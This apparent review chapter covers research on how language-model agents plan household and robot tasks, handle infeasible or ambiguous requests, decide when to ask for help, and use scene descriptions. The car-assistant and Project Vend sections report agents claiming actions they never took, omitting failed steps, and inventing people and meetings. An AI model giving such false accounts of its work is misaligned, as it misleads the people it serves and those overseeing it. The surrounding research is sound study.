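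The hazard checks name raw meat on a shared board, unwashed hands and uncooked eggs, which are among the hazards that the executor looks for. A model planning for a real kitchen would not have this advantage. Giving GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures also raised its share of error-free plans to 32%. These results show that models avoid hazards when a prompt mentions them, much as stating the couch's weight helped models choose to drive. No one has tested whether the same prompt would prevent a hazard that nobody listed, such as a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

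Three other methods for planning without feedback did poorly in this kitchen. *LLM+P*, in which the model translates the task into a formal language for a conventional planning program, failed on all 100 recipes. *RAP*, which searches possible plans by having the model predict their outcomes, produced only two or three valid steps per recipe. *ProgPrompt*, in which the model writes the plan as a computer program, produced slightly more error-free plans than the ordinary prompt (19%) but more failures per plan (4.47 against 2.86).

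### Why step-by-step feedback can miss the harm

Lu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 read the result of each action before choosing the next, using two existing methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue. The results per plan were:

| Method | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
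| Counterfactual foresight, without feedback | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback nearly eliminated immediate failures, because the executor reports each unmet precondition as soon as the agent runs into it. But it gave no warning about a dirty board, and latent failures rose by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions taken to recover from errors create more chances for contamination. Choosing one action at a time may also make the agent less likely to put the recipe's steps in a safe order, such as preparing the salad before the chicken. ReAct cost about 25 times as much to run as foresight.

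A study in other simulated homes seems to point the other way. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gives each task a goal and a safety condition, such as making toast and leaving the toaster switched off. When GPT-4.1-Mini acted one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first, its success rate on 100 VirtualHome tasks rose from 10% to 42%, and its safety rate from 8% to 24%. On 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, success rose from 32% to 60% and safety from 32% to 58%.

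VestaBench and SIMMER measure safety differently. In VestaBench, a plan that cannot run fails on both safety and success, so feedback that gets more plans to run raises both rates. SIMMER checks every plan for hazards, including plans that would have stopped early. The VirtualHome results fit SIMMER's finding in one respect, since the gap between success and safety grew from 2 points to 18. This is weak support, because the gap barely changed in BEHAVIOR and 30 of the VirtualHome tasks were harmful instructions that the agent should have refused.

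Sadhu and colleagues also removed the safety guidelines from the prompt. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, GPT-4.1-Mini's safety rate with ReAct fell from 60% to 28%, while its success rate fell only from 60% to 44%. The agent still received the simulator's response after every action, but those responses did not replace the missing guidelines. A simulator that accepts "switch on the toaster" would not normally report, several steps later, that the toaster is still on.

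## Tasks that the scene or the agent's own body makes impossible

A better plan would have kept the salad clean and switched off the toaster. But no plan can load a dishwasher in a kitchen that doesn't have one, so an agent that receives this request should decline and explain why. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates three situations in which an agent should hold back:

- *Infeasible tasks* lack something essential, and the agent can tell this from the request or the starting scene. It should stop and identify what is missing.
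- *Ambiguous tasks* have conflicting requirements or leave out something the agent needs to know, such as which of two bowls to heat. It should stop and point out the problem.
- *Traps* look feasible but contain an obstacle that the agent discovers only while working, such as a jammed drawer. It should stop when it finds the obstacle and report it.

### Why agents carry on

Much of a model's training rewards it for fulfilling requests. Suppose a model gets 1 point for completing a task and 0 for anything else, including an honest "I can't do that". If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, attempting earns $p$ points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model never gains by declining. If a failed attempt cost $c$ points, attempting would earn

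$p - c(1-p)$

and declining would be better whenever $p < c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 4 points, the model should attempt only tasks that it has at least an 80% chance of completing.

In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) give a similar explanation for the behaviour of agents in a simulated car. They argue that training rewards plausible answers over admitting failure, and that human raters reinforce this when they miss an omission.

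The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took software tasks that agents could complete and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. Nine models had to judge whether each of the 1,036 resulting tasks was feasible. The share of cases in which they wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. In a separate comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model continued more often than a smaller one, but larger Qwen models continued less often than smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each family's training matters more than model size, which is plausible, but they did not examine the training.

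### Requests that do not match the scene

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when a household request conflicts with the scene. They adapted prompts from the Embodied Agent Interface, which give the model a request and a list of objects with their states. The model only translates the request into formal goals, such as "washing machine: on" or "soap inside washing machine", which another component would then plan for.

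The researchers made 2,574 prompts for VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR by changing either the request or the scene:

- *Added distractor.* The request mentions an extra object that is not in the scene. For example, "Place books on the shelf" gains a warning not to bump into the printer.
- *Removed object.* The scene list loses one or more objects that the task needs, such as the washing machine.
- *Synonym.* The scene list uses another name for an object, such as "washer" for "washing machine".
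- *Contradictory scene.* The objects come from an unrelated scene, so a request to put soap in the washing machine may arrive with a list containing only a table and a plate.

The model should give the original goals when there is a distractor or a synonym, and no goals when an object has been removed or the scene is contradictory.

Chakraborty and colleagues counted hallucinated objects in two ways:

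$C_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad P_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{absent objects checked}}$

Suppose the researchers remove the soap and the washing machine, and the model mentions four objects in its goals, including the washing machine but not the soap. Then $C_O$ is 1/4 and $P_O$ is 1/2. Mentioning more objects that are in the scene would lower $C_O$ but leave $P_O$ unchanged.

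On the unchanged VirtualHome prompts, GPT-4o's $C_O$ was 1.0%. With contradictory scenes it was 36.8%. The table gives $P_O$ in VirtualHome, as a percentage, for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Added distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 37 | 27 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 47 | 22 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | 27 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 51 | 8 | 62 |
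| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 46 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

The stronger models almost always ignored a distractor, but most still tried to use objects the task needed even when they were missing from the scene. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

Two of the columns include mistakes that may do no harm. One model responded to the printer warning with the goal of not touching the printer. This counts as a hallucination, although a robot in a room without a printer would achieve the goal automatically. Writing "washing machine" when the list says "washer" could stop a simulator that needs exact names, but a person would understand it. The removed objects and contradictory scenes are better evidence that models accept impossible tasks.

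Hallucinations were much rarer in BEHAVIOR. With contradictory scenes, $P_O$ was zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 10% for GPT-4o. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that BEHAVIOR's requests spell out what to move and where, whereas VirtualHome has requests such as writing an email. The model has to work out that this involves a computer and a keyboard, and a model that is filling in unstated objects can easily add one that isn't there.

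Some models noticed that an object they needed was not listed but assumed it was in the home. A small DeepSeek model wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, "but it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". That inference would often be right in a real home, because people rarely list everything in a room. But the test treats anything unlisted as absent from the home, so a model has to know that the list is complete before it can conclude that the task is impossible.

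### Using a shower as a washing machine

A model can set goals that use only objects that are present and still get the task wrong. Asked to turn on a washing machine when the list of objects in the scene included a bathroom and a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, a model wrote that there was no cat, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. Claude and Gemini models gave these and similar answers, which count as free of hallucination because the shower and the trousers were on the list.

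The researchers examined only the goals and did not carry them out in simulation. But substitutions like this are probably harder to catch than invented objects, because an executor returns an error when told to use a washing machine that is absent but can carry out an instruction to turn on a shower that is present.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often models refused or gave no goals among the VirtualHome answers that mentioned no absent objects. With contradictory scenes, the rate was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the scene was missing only some of its objects, the rates ranged from 3% to 20% across five models.

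The low rates for removed objects may exaggerate the problem. If the soap is missing, an agent could reasonably load the washing machine and mention that there is no soap, but the test treats any goal as an error. The model must also output a list of goals, so it can report a problem only by leaving the list empty or departing from the format.

### Corrections and pictures

Chakraborty and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models a chance to correct their answers. One kind of feedback told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene. The other named the objects that the scene did not contain. The table gives $P_O$ in VirtualHome before and after:

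| Model | Situation | No feedback | General feedback | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Added distractor | 61 | 46 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contradictory scene | 66 | 59 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Added distractor | 81 | 65 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Contradictory scene | 67 | 61 | 35 |
| Qwen 14B | Added distractor | 73 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen 14B | Contradictory scene | 71 | 55 | 42 |

Naming the absent objects in the feedback nearly eliminated the distractors, which a model can drop without changing its plan. It helped less with contradictory scenes, where removing the absent objects leaves nothing sensible. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that models have trouble recognising infeasible tasks. However, the feedback did not mention that the models could decline, and its instruction to "refine" the answer suggests that a valid answer exists.

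A small test with images covered only added distractors, because the simulator's images would not have matched an altered scene. Three small vision-language models received the scene as an image, as text or as both. $P_O$ was 32% to 47% with the image alone, 30% to 41% with text alone and 24% to 36% with both. Adding the image to the text cut errors by five to nine points, but this is only weak evidence about whether an image would help a model notice that the washing machine is missing.

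### Missing functions in a car

Agents also have to recognise when they lack a capability. Kirmayr and colleagues tested this with a simulated in-car voice assistant that has 58 software tools for functions such as navigation, climate control and lighting. In 90 tasks they removed a tool, one of its settings or part of the information it returns, so that the agent could not do what the driver asked. The agent succeeded only if it acknowledged the limitation. Another language model, which knew what was missing, played the driver and judged whether the agent had done so.

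In one task, the driver wants the sunroof half open. The car's rules require the sunshade to be opened first, but the agent has no tool to open it. The agent found that the sunshade was closed, opened the sunroof and told the driver that the sunshade was now fully open.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of impossible tasks in which it admitted the limitation:

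| Model | Average single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74 | 82 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 74 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 56 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37 | 52 | 32 |

If GPT-5's attempts were independent, it would report the limitation all three times in about 41% of tasks ($0.74^3$) and fail to report it all three times in about 2%. The actual figures were 60% and 18%, so GPT-5 has consistent trouble reporting some missing functions. The project's website presents the 60% as evidence that the best model hallucinates 40% of the time, but GPT-5 failed in only 26% of single attempts.

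In later results, Kirmayr and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of the feasible tasks on all three attempts, the highest rate of any model, but consistently admitted that functions were missing in only 48% of the impossible tasks.

GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it could not do, which accounted for about 40% of the failures analysed. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it had been unable to take, such as a weather check before opening the sunroof (about 70% of its failures). A driver would find these omissions harder to notice.

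The simulated driver caused some of the failures. When the researchers inspected five runs of GPT-5, they found eight tasks that the model would have passed every time without the driver's mistakes. The true pass rates are therefore probably somewhat higher.

### Permission to refuse

Robot planners seldom refuse instructions unless encouraged to. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models photographs of indoor scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash questioned or declined 39.0% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.4% and GPT-5.4 12.9%. The models objected most often when an object was missing (41% on average) and hardly ever asked which of several similar objects the user meant (3%). GPT-5.4 declined one of the 50 instructions that broke a physical limit, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

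These rates are partly due to the prompt, which told the model to "Respond with what you would do to complete the task". Adding a paragraph that allowed refusal and listed the reasons for it raised the rate from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18% to 91% for Google's robot planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. But the correct response to every instruction in the test was to refuse or ask a question, so the test could not show whether the added paragraph also caused needless refusals, much as some prompts made models apply constraints that weren't there.

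Some responses counted as failures are reasonable. For example, Yeke and colleagues marked a model wrong for offering to scan the desk for a missing note and pick it up once found. According to the prompt, the robot could move around, and the note might have been somewhere the photograph did not show, such as behind the monitor.

Whether more reasoning helps is less clear. *The Reasoning Trap* gives models questions such as the current time in a particular village, without any tool for finding out, and its title states that *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found more invented tools as reasoning improved. Four other comparisons point both ways. The table gives the percentage of correct responses:

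| Correct response | Model | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining or questioning a robot instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini | 14 | 10 |
| Leaving out absent objects in a contradictory scene | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 38 |
| Admitting a missing car function | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 56 |
| Stopping when software tools are missing | Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 42 |

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues told models to judge feasibility before starting, while Yeke and colleagues told them to describe how they would complete the task. Reasoning may mostly help a model do what the prompt emphasises, including finding a way around an obstacle. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen model did slightly worse with reasoning even under Cheng and colleagues' instructions, and tended to suggest outside services instead of stopping.

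Separating planning from execution also reduced the errors. When one model planned the task and another carried it out, they wrongly continued with 2.6% to 19.6% of impossible tasks, depending on the pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities it needs, which exposes a missing one before the agent acts. The rates don't show how many feasible tasks the planners would have rejected.

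### Misjudging the agent's own body

An agent can describe the room correctly and still be wrong about what it can do there. Yeke and colleagues told their models that the robot could see only through the image and could move, grasp and push things. They then gave the models tasks that need another sense, such as checking whether an orange smelled bad. GPT-5.4 declined 8.5% of these requests. In one answer it planned to carry the item to an "odor sensor area", and in others to squeeze an object to find out whether it was soft.

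Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, but it had no body and could not move anything. Its instructions described it as a "digital agent" and said that people at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, could do physical work such as restocking.

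On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry goods, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later wrote that it had met with security, who told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had happened, but the agent stopped claiming to be a person.

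A lack of information cannot explain this, because the agent's instructions already stated what it was. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive (the agent thought it was using email when it was using Slack) and that models can behave unpredictably over long periods. The instructions may have contributed by calling the agent the "owner" of a vending machine and giving it a home office, since most text about shop owners describes people who can walk to a customer's desk. This was one episode with one model, so it does not show how often agents make such mistakes.

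### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that is unsure can ask a person, but it is hard to decide when, because a robot that asks about everything is little use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

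The robot's model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. Software adds a fifth option, E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability it gives to each one. These probabilities may be badly off, so the researchers first collect $N$ example scenarios for which they know the right answer. They choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$ and calculate the threshold as follows:

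1. For each example, take the probability $f$ that the model gave to the right option and compute the score $1 - f$. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
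4. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose that in nine examples the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. With an acceptable failure rate of 20%, the cutoff is the score in position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, counting from the lowest, which is 0.70. The robot therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

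Now someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| B: put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | Yes |
| C: put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | No |
| D: put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

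Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If A had a probability of 0.75 and no other option reached 0.30, the robot would go ahead without asking.

The method guarantees that, on average, the kept options include the right one in at least 80% of new scenarios. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because a poorly calibrated model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. A threshold calculated from a small set of examples can miss the 80% target by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the calculation so that the guarantee holds for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any of its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

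In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62%. With help, it completed the task in 76% of trials, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the method reached 87% in a test without the robot, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. According to Ren and colleagues, the main limitation is that the text must describe the objects fully and the robot must be able to carry out the actions. The method therefore assumes many of the conditions that an impossible task fails to meet.

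The robot can still catch some impossible tasks. If the washing machine is missing and the model spreads its probability between "turn on the shower" and option E, the robot will ask. But if the model gives the shower 0.90, only that option remains and the robot turns it on. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average over all scenarios. If 10% of requests were impossible and the robot got every one wrong, it could still reach 85% overall by getting about 94% of the others right.

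If the calibration examples included impossible tasks, with E as the right answer, the guarantee would cover those tasks only as part of the average over all tasks. A guarantee for impossible tasks alone would require calibrating on them separately, and the robot would have to know which kind of task it faced before choosing a threshold. Ren and colleagues tested mainly unclear instructions, uncertain preferences and choices such as the two bowls, so their experiments do not show how often the method would detect a request that nobody could carry out.

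## Written descriptions of the environment

Ren and colleagues' method for deciding when a robot should ask a person assumes that the text describes the objects fully. No text could give every fact about a kitchen, so how much a description has to include depends on what the agent might do there. For every action the agent might choose, the description has to settle whether each precondition holds. If $A$ is the set of available actions, $\text{Pre}(a)$ the preconditions of action $a$ and $D$ the description, this means that

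$D \vdash p \ \text{ or } \ D \vdash \neg p \quad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ and } p \in \text{Pre}(a)$

where $D \vdash p$ means that $p$ follows from the description. The description also has to include each action's effects and the facts that make an action harmful, such as raw chicken juice on a cutting board.

A complete list of facts makes the condition easier to meet, because an agent that knows nothing is missing can treat every unlisted fact as false. But if the writer forgets to list "the fridge is closed", the agent will wrongly conclude that the fridge is open.

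### Heating the salmon at four levels of description

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) includes "microwave salmon" among its test tasks. Suppose the salmon is in a closed fridge and someone has left a steel fork in the closed microwave. The robot has one gripper, which must be empty to open or close a door or press a button.

| Description | What the agent reads | Errors it can prevent | Errors that remain |
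|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | "Heat the salmon in the microwave" | None | Using objects the kitchen lacks |
| Object list | Salmon, fridge, microwave, fork, plate, counter | Hallucinated objects | Reaching into a closed fridge |
| Objects with states | Salmon in fridge, fork in microwave, both doors closed | Wrong-state errors, heating the fork | Opening the microwave while holding the salmon |
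| States, action rules and body | One gripper, which must be empty to open a door | Exceeding the limits of the body | Losing track during the plan, hazards nobody listed |

A model given only the instruction has to guess what the kitchen contains. Singh and colleagues give the example of a plan that starts by taking the salmon out of a grocery bag, although there may be no bag and the robot may have no "take out" action.

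An object list rules out using the bag. If the list is complete and has no salmon, it also shows that the task is impossible. The list includes a fork, but the agent learns that the fork is in the microwave only if the description also gives the objects' states. The model must then know that metal can spark in a microwave, which people have often written about.

An agent that knows the state of each object but not what its own body can do may carry the salmon to the microwave and then be unable to open the door while holding it. If the agent also knows the rules for its body, it can work out a plan that succeeds. It opens the microwave, moves the fork to the counter, opens the fridge, fetches the salmon, puts it in the microwave, closes the door, presses start and goes back to close the fridge.

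The models in SIMMER often failed to use the information in their prompts, even though those prompts were close to the fullest level of description. Even the fullest description here omits facts that could matter, such as whether the microwave is plugged in.

### Planning without states

*LOTA-BENCH* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested a planner on household tasks in AI2-THOR without giving it object states. The planner received the instruction, some worked examples and 214 permitted skills, such as "pick up the apple". The software restricted the model to these skills, so the model could not invent an action. But the skills came from the training tasks, not the current room, so they could include objects that the room lacked.

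GPT-3 completed 21% of the 208 tasks. Choi and colleagues sorted its 162 failures by cause. In 21 of them the agent made an error such as reaching for an object inside a closed drawer, and in 15 it made an error such as trying to put an object on a full table. Information about the state of the environment could have prevented these 36 failures, which would have raised the success rate to about 39% at most. Most of the other failures were poor choices of action or object, such as picking up a pan instead of a pot.

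The researchers also tried supplying the missing state after a failure, with a message such as "the object is not visible because it is in the drawer". The largest Llama 2 model then completed 50 tasks instead of 45, and a smaller one completed 37 instead of 44, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Training on the simulator's own tasks had a much larger effect, raising one model's success rate from 14% to 60%. When moved to VirtualHome, however, the trained planner achieved only 10% of the subgoals, compared with 32% for the untrained one. The training probably taught it the kinds of task and rules found in AI2-THOR. A written description would likewise have to state the tasks and rules of each new environment.

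### Descriptions written as programs

Singh and colleagues describe the environment as a computer program. One line imports the available actions, another lists the objects, and a few complete programs show how to do other chores. The model then writes a program for the new chore.

The prompt contains no states, but the program can check them as it runs. An *assertion* is a line that tests whether something is true and gives a recovery step in case it is not:

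```
assert('microwave' is 'opened')
    else: open('microwave')
putin('salmon', 'microwave')
```

At each assertion, the software gives a language model the relevant part of the simulator's state as text and asks whether the condition holds. This lets the prompt stay short, but a condition is checked only if the model writes an assertion for it. Singh and colleagues found that an agent looking for an object in a cabinet might not plan to open the cabinet.

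This recovery step also assumes that the agent has a free hand, because it is already holding the salmon when it opens the microwave. That works in VirtualHome, where an agent can hold two objects, but the robot with one gripper would be unable to open the door.

In ten VirtualHome tasks with five runs each, GPT-3 succeeded in 34% of runs with the full prompt, 28% without assertions and none when the prompt listed the objects and examples in ordinary language. Some of the failures with ordinary language may have come from translation rather than the prompt's format, because a second, much smaller model had to translate those plans into actions. The gain from assertions is also uncertain, because Choi and colleagues found that changing the examples in the prompt could move a model's success rate between 10% and 18%.

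All five attempts at "microwave salmon" failed, and about a quarter of the actions could not be carried out. The scoring was also strict, since the salmon had to end up in one particular place even if another was just as sensible.

### Leaving the planning to a solver

In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' *LLM+P* (2023), the language model writes the description, and a conventional search program called a solver writes the plan. Both use the planning domain definition language (PDDL), a formal notation for actions and states. A human expert writes the preconditions and effects of every action once. For each new task, the model translates an ordinary description into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. In a simplified version of the notation, the salmon task might look like this:

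```
(:init (robot-at counter) (hand-empty)
       (in salmon fridge) (closed fridge)
       (in fork microwave) (closed microwave))
(:goal (heated salmon))
```

The solver updates the state exactly after each action, so its record of the gripper and doors stays correct. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven domains, including stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing tyres. GPT-4 alone produced correct plans for about 17% of the problems, compared with about 69% when it used the solver. The method solved no problems when GPT-4 was not given an example of a problem and its translation.

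Most of the remaining failures were translation errors. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, GPT-4 failed to record which tiles were connected, and the solver solved none of the 20 problems.

The solver treats anything missing from the starting state as false, so the effect of an omission depends on the fact:

- Without `(hand-empty)`, the solver finds no plan, and someone can look for the mistake.
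- Without `(closed fridge)`, it assumes that the fridge is open, and the robot fails when it reaches for the salmon.
- Without `(in fork microwave)`, every step runs and the robot heats the fork.

Even if the description lists the fork, a solver will leave it in the microwave unless someone also writes a rule against switching on a microwave with metal inside, because the solver has no general knowledge about metal. A solver looking for the shortest plan will also leave the fridge open, because nothing in the goal requires closing it. A solver's guarantee of a correct plan therefore offers little protection against latent failures like these. The method has also done badly where the translation itself is difficult, as with SIMMER's recipes.

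### Tables of affordances

A solver needs to know which objects each action can apply to, and writing this down for every object is slow. In *AutoGPT+P*, Birr, Pohl and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT fill in a table of 70 object types and 40 affordances, such as whether a knife can cut, and compared its answers with their own.

The form of the question made a large difference. When GPT-4 listed all of an object's affordances at once, 59% of those it named were right, and it found 67% of the right ones. When it answered separate yes-or-no questions and software combined the answers, the figures rose to 87% and 91%. Small errors still add up, as they do over the steps of a long plan. If a task needed four entries and each was missed independently, all four would be in the table only about 69% of the time. The chance is probably better for common objects such as fridges.

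The table records nothing about the robot, and Birr and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from Gibson's idea of affordances. They instead give each agent a separate list of capabilities. If only the human can open a milk bottle, the solver assigns that step to the human. When the robot can do a step, the solver favors it, because the researchers set the cost of a human action at 1,000 and of a robot action at 1. But the lists contain general abilities such as grasping, and do not record whether a particular mug is too wide for the gripper. The table also describes types of object, so a sealed bottle and an open one have the same entry.

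The table is useful when an object is missing. If there is no glass for the milk, the software asks the language model which affordances the task needs, removes the objects that lack them and has the model choose from the rest. With 70 objects in the scene, this method found an acceptable substitute in 80% of tests, compared with 67% when GPT-4 chose directly. With only five objects, both methods reached 90%. The difference at 70 objects is about four of the 30 test scenarios, but GPT-3.5 improved much more, from 33% to 80%.

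### Choosing which facts to report

The examples so far have involved one small kitchen, where someone could write down every relevant fact. This is impractical for larger scenes. With fifty objects and five relations between pairs, such as "inside" and "next to", there are 50 × 49 × 5 = 12,250 possible facts. Pairs matter because many actions involve two objects. *TESS* (2026) describes actions in VirtualHome as taking up to two objects, as in putting a mug back on a table.

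A complete description of an environment can leave out false facts, which are most of the possible ones. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,908 facts about a house with 388 objects in *OntoPlan*, although five relations among that many objects would allow about 750,000. Their software then added facts that follow from the recorded ones, such as that an object in the robot's hand is in the same room as the robot, which brought the total to 19,394. A person or program still has to decide which of these facts the model should read.

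A *scene graph* helps by organising the facts. It stores places and objects as nodes and connects the related ones. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) uses graphs in which floors contain rooms, and rooms contain furniture and objects. The node for a coffee machine gives its location, its state (off), its position and the actions it allows, such as turning it on.

The model first receives only the top level of the description, then opens rooms that seem relevant and closes those that aren't. For an office with 37 rooms, the starting description took 878 tokens (word fragments) instead of 6,731. GPT-4 found the objects it needed in 87% of simple searches and 73% of complex ones, while people found them every time. It consistently failed on requests such as finding an office without a cabinet. Because these require checking that something is absent, the model cannot stop at the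 first promising room.

Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, put the graph in a database instead and let the model write queries, such as a search for all bags in the lounge. Their larger graph covered a summer camp about a kilometre across, and its full text would have taken about 17 million tokens. For comparison, they also gave the model a shortened version of the whole graph, which still took about 580,000. The table shows GPT-4.1's percentage of correct answers to questions about the scene and of correct translations of instructions into formal goals:

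| Task | Graph in the prompt | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, one floor of a building | 75 | 85 |
| Questions, summer camp | 33 | 77 |
| Instructions, one floor of a building | 65 | 65 |
| Instructions, summer camp | 41 | 56 |

Queries helped most in the large scene. Part of the advantage comes from the database doing arithmetic that the model would otherwise have to do from coordinates, such as finding the nearest bag. Stronger models wrote better queries. Claude Opus 4.1 translated 80% of the camp instructions correctly, and GPT-5 translated 70%.

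Nam and colleagues obtained a different result for homes. They tested 150 tasks in houses with 50 to 1,269 objects, using GPT-4o throughout. Their full system lets the model query the scene and state the goal, and a solver then writes the plan. They compared it with a version that put the whole scene in the prompt and a version in which GPT-4o wrote the plan itself:

| Version | Tasks completed, smallest scenes | Tasks completed, largest scenes | Tokens per task, largest scenes |
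|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 84% | 19,700 |
| Whole scene in the prompt | 86% | 84% | 72,700 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 32% | 36% | 26,900 |

Selecting facts saved tokens but barely affected success. The two studies may have reached different results because the prompts for the largest houses reached only about 62,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the length of the camp description. A model can probably find what it needs in a prompt of that length.

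The version in which GPT-4o wrote the plan tests the fullest level of description fairly directly. GPT-4o received the relevant facts, the formal goals and the rules for every action, and still failed about two thirds of the tasks. Some of the failures came from having to write the whole plan in one attempt, while the full system could divide the task into parts and revise a failed plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

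The full system also beat SayPlan, which completed 27% of the same tasks. Nam and colleagues built their own version of SayPlan for this comparison, so differences from the original may explain part of the gap.

A model may not know which facts to query, because the relevant facts depend on its plan and the plan depends on those facts. These scores don't capture that weakness. For example, a model asked to heat salmon has little reason to ask about forks. As with the car wash, stating the overlooked fact helps only if someone knows which fact to state.

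Nam and colleagues' software partly avoids the problem when it prepares the starting state for the solver. It takes the objects in the goal and adds whatever contains them, supports them or is inside them. If the goal mentions the microwave, the software would include the fork inside it, but it would probably miss a puddle on the floor between the fridge and the microwave.

The system can also enforce conditions that must hold throughout a plan. When someone asks to open every door except the one to the home office, it blocks any step that would open that door. The same mechanism could block running the microwave with metal inside, but only if the user or the model stated that condition.

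### Out-of-date facts and mismatched names

A description that was complete when someone wrote it can be wrong by the time the robot acts. Rana and colleagues' system assumes that objects stay where they were when the robot mapped the building, so it would look in the fridge for the salmon even if someone had already eaten it.

Some systems update the description during a task. *L3M+P* (2025) extends LLM+P with a stored record of the current state, so nobody has to describe the scene again for each task. Nam and colleagues' software updates its record by applying the expected effects of each action. This works if the action succeeds, but if the salmon slips from the gripper, the record will still show the robot holding it, and the solver will plan the next steps from that incorrect record. Singh and colleagues left assertions out of their tests on a real robot arm because they couldn't track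 the state reliably enough to check them.

Names cause a different problem, because the person and the description may use different words for the same object. Some models failed to connect "washing machine" with "washer" when Chakraborty and colleagues changed the name. A model can also connect a name with the wrong object. When Singh and colleagues asked their robot to sort bottles into a box, the model treated a soup can as a bottle.

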